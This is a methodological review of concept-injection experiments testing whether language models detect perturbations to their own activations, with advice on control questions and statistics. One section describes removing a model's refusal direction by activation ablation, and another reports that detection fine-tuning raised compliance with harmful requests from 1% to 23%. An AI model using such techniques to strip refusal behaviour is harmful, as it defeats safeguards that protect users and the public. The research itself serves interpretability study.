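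Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, strongly affects false alarms. Lindsey compared Claude models with "helpful-only" variants, which share the same pretraining but were post-trained to avoid refusals. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only variants did better. Lindsey infers that post-training can affect how well a model's underlying ability is brought out. But several helpful-only variants also gave many false alarms, as did the models with only pretraining. A model that refuses less may simply say "yes" more often, whether or not it has been perturbed.

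Macar and colleagues give hit and false-alarm rates for Gemma3-27B. With only pretraining, the model reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in 39.5–41.7% of trials with one, at strengths up to 4. It answered "yes" readily but could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The post-trained version had nearly the same hit rate, reporting an average of 38.2% of injections across 500 concepts at strength 4, but it gave no false alarms.

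The researchers then used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, to find which stage matters. False alarms stayed high after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. They fell to about zero after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers also ran DPO themselves, with 5,000 pairs and several variations.

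| Training applied to the supervised version of OLMo | Hits minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| More imitation, of the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies randomly mixed up | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies swapped | −21.8 |

The subject of the training data mattered little. DPO worked about as well when all the pairs were multilingual examples (+14.9), and leaving out any one subject, such as safety or mathematics, still gave a clearly positive score. To acquire the pattern, the model seems to need practice in ranking a better reply above a worse one, but it doesn't need examples about safety.

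Macar and colleagues conclude that the ability to detect injections emerges from this training, but the same pattern could arise without detection. A pretrained model that answers "yes" 42% of the time has little confidence for an injection to disrupt. Once training has made the model answer "no" confidently, the same disruption can produce a "yes". Injections could also make "yes" more likely for some concepts and less likely for others. These effects could cancel in the average when the model starts near 50%, but a model that nearly always answers "no" has little room to go lower, so only the increases show up. The negative scores may also come from the grading, because the grader counted incoherent replies as "no" and injection makes replies less coherent.

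Lost confidence alone can't fully explain the post-trained Gemma's results. The model reported the injection at least 90% of the time for 55 of the 500 concepts and never reported it for another 63. A loss of confidence can't raise the rate of "yes" above 50%. Both extremes could arise if the injection's push on the answer varies by concept. In that case, the pretrained model's answers should also differ sharply between concepts, even though its average stays near 42%. A breakdown by concept would test this.

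The better evidence for something more elaborate comes from inside the model. Macar and colleagues identified "gate" features, components of the later layers that push the answer toward "No". They are most active when nothing has been injected and weaken as an injection grows, whatever its direction. This pattern is strong in the post-trained Gemma and much weaker in the pretrained one. Restoring the top gates to their normal level during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their weakened level with no injection produced false reports of detection up to 25.1% of the time.

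This explains how an injection overcomes the default, but not what the gates normally do. Many of them respond to text in or just before negative answers to questions, which suggests a fairly general role in saying "no". If they also support the "no" to "Is Australia larger than Asia?", weakening them amounts to a loss of confidence, and we know its mechanism. If they mainly support denials about injected thoughts, the effect is more specific. Asking a few unrelated questions while holding the gates at their weakened level would help to tell which is true.

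### Removing refusals and adding a trained vector

Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also teaches them to deny having thoughts. To test this, they took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. This gives a refusal direction *r* at each layer. They then removed much of each activation *h* along that direction:

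h′ = h − w · (h·r / ‖r‖²) · r

The weight *w* sets how much of the refusal direction to remove. In Gemma3-27B at strength 2, removing it raised hits from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both reported an injection and named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Removing a random direction usually brought no such gain in Gemma and four other models, so the effect is specific to refusal.

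Macar and colleagues describe the rise in hits from 10.8% to 63.8% as an increase in true detection, but the figures are also consistent with a looser criterion and no gain in sensitivity. The rise corresponds to 2.7 logits. If removing refusals added 2.7 logits on every trial, false alarms would rise from about 0.5% to 7.3%, and a starting rate of 0.5% has about a one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms in 200 uninjected trials. The wider claim that models can report more injections than they normally do would still hold, since a looser criterion would reveal a difference that was already there. But any doubts about the original 10.8%, such as a push toward "yes", also apply to the 63.8%.

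The second method adds a constant vector to the model's activations at layer 29, without targeting refusals. Macar and colleagues trained this bias vector on 400 concepts so that the model would report an injection and name the concept when there was one, and deny an injection otherwise. On 100 new concepts, the hit rate rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms, and the rate of correct reports that also named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

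The logit lens showed that the trained vector contains a general "YES" direction, which becomes prominent a few layers later. Macar and colleagues think this direction offsets the gates that favour "No". That is a change in the criterion almost by definition, and the lack of false alarms isn't strong evidence against it. A rise of 74.7 points requires a push of at least 3.9 logits. If the gap between "Yes" and "No" was −10 logits without an injection, a push of that size would raise it to about −6, and the model would give a false alarm only about once in 450 trials.

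However, the vector still improved the model's naming of the concept by 21.9 points when the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply for it, so that it had already claimed a detection. A lean toward "yes" can't explain this gain, because the "yes" was already written. But the gain is evidence of better naming, which the training had rewarded directly, and naming can improve without better detection.

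The vector didn't improve the model's self-knowledge in general. Macar and colleagues also tested whether Gemma could recognise replies that someone else had written into its side of the conversation. With the vector, it recognised 16.1% of them instead of 36.3%, while false alarms fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. At these rates, *d′* fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 and *c* rose from about 1.0 to 1.4, so the model became less sensitive and more biased toward accepting a text as its own. When a hint had changed its answer to a test question, it also mentioned the hint less often in its reasoning (21.5% instead of 37.5% on one benchmark). Its replies were about half as long, and Macar and colleagues attribute the worse results to the short, assertive answers used in training.

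### Models trained to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injections and name the concept. The training included cases in which a vector was present but the right answer was negative, so a model that learned to say "yes" to every disturbance would have done badly. In a quarter of the examples, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. In an eighth, the vector was random noise with the same magnitude as a concept vector, and another eighth had no injection.

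The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from 7.9% to 95.5% detection on 121 new concepts and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3% detection. None of the seven models gave a false alarm on clean trials, but with 125 such trials in the evaluation, a true rate of up to about 2% remains possible. In a separate comparison of injection positions, Gemma 2 9B gave false alarms 4–6% of the time.

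Training can also make a model lean toward "yes" without improving detection. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B with injections a quarter of the way through its layers, it claimed to detect one on every clean trial. The paper lists a 44% detection rate, which conflicts with the accompanying note that the model always claimed detection, but either way the model was useless as a detector.

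They ran their controls under perturbation on Gemma 2 9B, with the vector at its usual, later layer. Gemma reported an injection for 6% of random vectors, but random vectors are a weak test for a push toward "yes". In a better test, they asked about one concept while injecting another. A model that only leaned toward "yes" would have agreed with the suggestion, but Gemma named the injected concept 89% of the time. When they put a misleading concept in the system prompt instead, Gemma named the injected one 70% of the time.

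These controls make a pure lean toward "yes" unlikely in that model, but none of them is an unrelated question asked under injection. One would be useful because training may have improved detection partly by weakening refusals. After detection training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without injection, up from 1%, and removing refusals from Gemma raised its detection rate. Weaker refusals can't explain the whole improvement, because a looser criterion for saying "yes" would not teach an untrained model to name the injected concept over the one in the prompt.

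The models in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* learned a different task, choosing which of ten sentences contained the injection. Averaged over layters and strengths, the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 1B, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. The model learned to use information about where the vector was, although training with random vectors produced only 14.9% accuracy.

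The claim that this skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger is less convincing. After a version of the training that also taught Llama 1B to name the concept, its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, about level with the 50% expected from guessing, although some combinations of layer and strength reached 100%.

Every trial in the localisation test contained an injection, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate. The training prompt included the claim of detection, so the model only had to fill in the sentence number. The experimenters gave yes-or-no questions with factual controls only to Llama 8B, and only before training. A model that can find an injected sentence 60% of the time might still say yes every time it is asked whether a conversation contains an injection.

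## How should the controls be designed, analysed and reported?

Experimenters need control questions that cover a range of default answers and resemble the detection question in most other respects, so that they can predict how far an injection's general effects alone would shift the answer to the detection question. They should also decide how to analyse the results before seeing them.

### Choosing questions by their measured defaults

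A question with an obvious answer may not have a firm default in every model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues counted "Can diamonds be destroyed by ordinary household fires?" among their firm "no" questions for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but the much larger Qwen3-235B answered "yes" when Lederman and Mahowald asked it. Experimenters should therefore write many more questions than they need, perhaps 200, and run each one once without an injection, using the same model and prompt as the real experiment. They can then choose controls by the yes-no gap. If the detection question starts at −4 logits, a set of 25 controls might look like this.

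| Default gap | Questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 10 | Predict the shift on the detection question directly |
| Below −9 | 5 | Show how much of a firm "no" survives |
| −1 to +1 | 5 | Show a push toward "yes" with little interference from lost confidence |
| Above +4 | 5 | Separate a push from lost confidence, which moves these answers the other way |

The matched controls in the first row should have the most questions, because comparing against them doesn't depend on a theory of how shifts vary with the default. Several of these questions should contain false claims set in the same story about a researcher and a model, to catch any bias specific to that framing.

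Some controls may overlap in meaning with the injected concepts. Lindsey's 50 words include "phones", "oceans" and "memories", and his control questions ask whether the model can make phone calls, whether humans can breathe underwater, and whether the model remembers earlier conversations. Injecting "phones" could change the answer about phone calls through its meaning alone. The experimenter only has to discard that pairing and can still use the question with other concepts.

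### Keeping everything else the same

The controls and the detection question should share the same vectors, layers, injection strengths and sampling settings. They should also have about the same number of perturbed tokens, because if the vector is active throughout the question, as in Lindsey's design, a long question receives it at more positions than a short one. If the detection question also asks what the thought is about, the controls should have a similar follow-up.

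The answer format can greatly change the size of a measured effect. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, a vector derived from yes-or-no answers moved the model toward the verdict "correct" by 2.39 logits per unit of strength when the answers were "Yes" and "No", by 1.30 when they were A and B, and by only 0.46 when those letters were swapped. If the detection question asked for yes or no and the controls asked for A or B, a difference like this could be mistaken for an effect specific to detection.

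Even when every question has the same format, a vector may push the model toward an answer label instead of a judgment. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control*, built vectors from prompts in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then changed the meanings to A "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The vectors still pushed the model toward the letters that had originally stood for the target verdicts, by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, and moved it slightly away from the verdicts themselves, by 0.33. Concept vectors built from requests such as "Tell me about bread" are less prone to this problem, because those requests contain no answer options. A vector trained to make a model report injections could well have the problem, so experimenters should repeat the whole set of questions with different answer labels.

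The controls also need a fixed rule for reading the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues began the model's reply with "The answer is", which makes "yes" or "no" the natural next word, and for the logit lens they added up the probabilities of different spellings. Without that opening, the first words may not give the model's final answer. With "amphitheaters" injected, Claude Opus 4.1 once denied detecting a thought, mentioned amphitheaters by accident, remarked "wait, that's odd", then said it did detect one. A measurement at the start of the reply would record a "no", while a grader reading the whole reply might record a "yes".

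### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter measures five controls and the detection question before and during the same injection. All the figures are made up, and five controls are too few for a real experiment.

| Question | Before | During injection | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very firm "no" control | −10 | −5.5 | +4.5 |
| Firm "no" control | −6 | −3.1 | +2.9 |
| Matched control | −4 | −1.9 | +2.1 |
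| Weak "no" control | −2 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Firm "yes" control | +5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| Detection question | −4 | +1 | +5.0 |

The controls lie on a straight line. From the first to the last, the starting gap rises by 15 logits and the gap under injection by 9, so the fraction of the original lead that remains is *k* = 9/15 = 0.6. The line's height at a starting gap of zero gives the push toward "yes", *b* = 3.5 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.5. For a question that starts at −4, the line predicts

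0.6 × (−4) + 0.5 = −1.9

The detection question reaches +1, so the specific effect *s* is 1 − (−1.9) = 2.9 logits. The other 2.1 logits of its shift are general: 1.6 from lost confidence and 0.5 from the push. The general effects alone would have raised the probability of "yes" from 1.8% to 13%, while the full shift raises it to 73%.

Subtracting a single badly chosen control would give a very different result. The specific effect would be 0.5 logits with the very firm "no" control and 6.5 with the firm "yes" control.

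### How uncertain is the specific effect?

Real controls won't fall exactly on a line. Each question has quirks of wording and subject that make it move a little more or less than its default predicts, and the detection question has quirks too. The scatter of the controls around the line shows how large a deviation we should expect without any detection. If σ is the standard deviation of that scatter, *n* the number of controls and *g* a question's starting gap, the 95% interval for the specific effect is

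s ± t · σ · √(1 + 1/n + (g of the detection question − mean g)² / Σ(g − mean g)²)

The sum covers all the controls. The multiplier *t* comes from a standard table and is 3.18 for five controls and about 2.07 for 25. With five controls and a scatter of 0.8 logits, the interval is 2.9 ± 2.8, which barely excludes zero. With a scatter of 1 logit, it would be 2.9 ± 3.5, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether there was a specific effect. With 25 controls and the same scatter, the interval narrows to about 2.9 ± 2.1.

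Adding more controls hardly helps, because the 1 under the square root represents the quirks of the detection question itself. To reduce that term, the experimenter has to ask the detection question in several ways and average the results. The versions must differ in substance, since ten near-copies would share the same quirks.

The calculation also assumes that the shift depends linearly on the default, which nobody has established for concept injection. An experimenter can check this by predicting each control's shift from the other controls, or by fitting the controls that default to "no" and those that default to "yes" separately. If the relationship isn't linear, the matched controls still give a usable prediction, but *k* and *b* no longer have a simple interpretation.

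In the worked example, the split between *k* and *b* is less reliable than the estimate of the specific effect, because only one control starts above zero. If that control had stayed at +5 during the injection, the fitted push would have risen from 0.5 to 1.1 logits. The specific effect would have fallen only from 2.9 to 2.7, because the detection question starts near the middle of the controls. If it had started at −15, far from the middle, the line's prediction for it would have been guesswork.

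*k* and *b* may also differ between vectors, so it is worth fitting the line separately for each concept and then averaging the specific effects. The average will be nearly the same as the effect from a single fit to pooled data, but the separate fits show whether a few concepts produce most of the effect.

### How many trials, and how many questions?

Some experimenters can only count answers, for instance because they can't see a model's logits. If the model never says "yes" to a control, the usual textbook confidence interval is useless. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that it shrinks to zero width when every answer is the same, which wrongly implies certainty. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

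The rule of three also gives a quick upper limit. If an event never occurs in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which nobody suffers a given side effect. If a model never answers "yes" in 50 trials, the limit is 6%, and if it never does in 750 trials, the limit is 0.4%.

Even under the second limit, a control that started at −10 logits could have shifted by 4.5 logits without being detected. The limit also applies only to the average rate across the 750 trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* spreads the 750 trials for each control question over 75 combinations of layer and strength, so each combination has only 10 trials. No "yes" in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

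Repeating a question also can't make up for having few questions. If five controls all stay put, even after thousands of trials each, up to 45% of similar questions could still be ones that the injection would move. With 20 controls that limit falls to 14%. (Both figures treat the controls as a random sample of similar questions, which is generous.)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why it is wrong to pool all the answers as if they were independent. Several answers to one question share whatever is peculiar to that question. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large. The survey researcher's correction, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, is to divide the number of trials by

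1 + ρ(m − 1)

where *m* is the number of trials per question and ρ measures how much answers to the same question resemble one another. If ρ is 0.2, 750 trials spread over five questions are worth about 24 independent ones. The same 750 trials spread over 50 questions are worth almost 200.

Corrections of this kind become unreliable when there are few groups. According to *GYROval*, with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8–12% of the time. For claims about language models in general, each model is a group, so Sridharan's study of 14 models falls within that range.

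When logits are available, Miller recommends using the next-token probabilities directly, which removes the noise from sampling. An experimenter who needs full replies should average the replies to each question first, then calculate the error across questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier answers. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero turns evenly spread probabilities into all-or-nothing answers and triples the variance between questions.

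### "No significant rise" is not the same as no rise

An experiment can miss a rise because it is too small. To claim that an injection leaves the controls essentially unchanged, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. This requires choosing a margin, the largest shift that would be too small to matter, before seeing the results. For a detection question at −4 logits, a margin of 1 logit seems reasonable, because a shift of that size would raise "yes" only from 1.8% to 4.7%. For a question at −1, the same margin would be far too generous, because it would allow "yes" to rise from 27% to 50%.

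The experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average shift on the matched controls and checks whether all of it lies between −1 and +1 logits. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range. Suppose the average shift is 0.2 logits and the standard deviation between questions is 0.8. With 16 matched controls, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.55, so the general effect is smaller than the margin. With four controls, it runs from −0.74 to 1.14, which extends past +1. Neither result is significantly different from zero, but only the result with 16 controls supports the claim that the injection hardly affects these questions.

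A claim that a model detects nothing also needs an interval. If the specific effect is 0.1 logits with an interval from −3 to +3, the experiment does not establish whether the model detects the perturbation.

### Choosing the layer and strength

Most injection experiments try many layers and strengths, and many report the best setting. If the experimenter picks that setting and measures the effect from the same trials, luck inflates the result. Suppose the true rate of "yes" on the detection question is 10% at each of 40 settings, with 50 trials at each. The best setting then has a 63% chance of showing 20% or more. The control results at that setting aren't inflated in this way, because the experimenter didn't use them to choose it. The comparison can therefore show an effect specific to the detection question even if the injection affects both kinds of question equally.

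Forced-choice tests, in which a lean toward "yes" doesn't help, have the same weakness. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Llama 3B had to find the injected sentence among ten. Before training, it scored 100% at its best setting and 14.4% on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The 100% may be real at that setting, but a reader who saw only one of the two figures would get a misleading impression of the model.

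Filters can have a similar effect. For Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which detection was at least 25% at the best layer and at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer. An appendix reports the weaker strengths they excluded. But average detection will be higher across strengths that had to pass a detection threshold than across all the strengths tested.

The best remedy is to choose the setting with one group of concepts and questions, then test it once with another. Gao and colleagues did this by fixing the vector, layer and strength before trying any new answer format. Near-copies of a question should all go into the same group, or the second test will partly repeat the first. An experimenter who would rather report every setting can use Holm's correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to all the comparisons.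 With 40 settings, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on.

### Replies that are neither yes nor no

Strong injections make some replies incoherent, and experimenters often leave these out, so the injection affects which trials are counted. This removes the vectors that disrupt the model most, which are also the ones most likely to have weakened its "no" on the controls. The remaining control answers can look stable just because those trials were excluded.

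Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found a similar problem with steering meant to reduce social bias. They used a benchmark whose questions offer "unknown" as an answer. One of its scores multiplies the model's preference for stereotyped answers by how often it answers something other than "unknown", so a model that chooses "unknown" more often looks less biased. On ambiguous questions about age, steering Qwen2.5-7B cut the share of definite answers from 98% to 65%, and the bias score fell from 0.34 to 0.10. On questions where the text settled the answer, a second score, which ignores "unknown" replies, rose slightly, from 0.007 to 0.027.

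That second score has the opposite weakness, because steering changes which questions the model answers. Li and colleagues therefore reweighted the steered answers so that each question template counted as much as it had before steering. This removed more than half of the score's apparent worsening. An injection experiment could similarly give every concept equal weight, however many of its replies were coherent. Reweighting can't help with a concept that produced no coherent replies.

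Experimenters should at least report how many replies to each question were "yes", "no" and neither. Suppose that 100 injections produce 20 "yes" answers, 20 "no" answers and 60 incoherent replies. The rate of "yes" is 50% among coherent replies and 20% among all replies. If the incoherent replies had all been "yes", it would be 80%. A conclusion that holds for every rate from 20% to 80% doesn't depend on how the incoherent replies are counted. If the conclusion holds for only part of that range, the experimenter can use a weaker injection, or compare only those concepts whose injection produced coherent replies to both the detection question and the controls. Measuring logits doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits means little when the model gives almost no probability to either answer.

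### Reading the results

The most useful data to publish are each question's gap before and during every injection, along with the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Readers can then fit their own line and choose their own margin.

It also helps to write down, before running the experiment, what each possible result would mean. Such a list would have made the two opposite readings of one correlation in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* less likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues include a table showing which of their results each explanation can and cannot account for. A general version for yes-or-no tests could look like this.

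| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| All kinds of control stay within the margin, and the detection question moves well beyond it | The injection has an effect specific to the detection question, which may be detection or a response to something else about the question |
| All questions, including the detection question, move toward "yes" by similar amounts | A push toward "yes", with no evidence of detection |
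| Firm "no" and firm "yes" answers both move toward zero, undecided ones stay put, and the detection question lies on the line | Lost confidence, or scrambled answers if the individual gaps remain large, with no evidence of detection |
| The controls move, and the detection question lies above the line by more than the interval allows | A general effect plus a specific one, whose size is *s* and not the whole rise in "yes" |
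| The detection question lies clearly below the line | A specific effect toward "no", which doesn't support a claim that the model reports injections |
| Unrelated facts stay put, but false claims in the same framing move as much as the detection question | A bias within the framing or a misplaced detection; cannot tell which |
| The effect appears at the chosen setting but clearly vanishes with new concepts and questions | Probably a product of selection, with no evidence of a general ability |
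| The model never says "yes" to firm "no" controls, and the gaps are unknown | The model doesn't agree with everything; beyond that, cannot tell |
| The interval for *s* includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter | Cannot tell |
| The controls don't follow a line, and none of them match the detection question's default | Cannot tell |
| The conclusion changes with the treatment of incoherent replies | Cannot tell |
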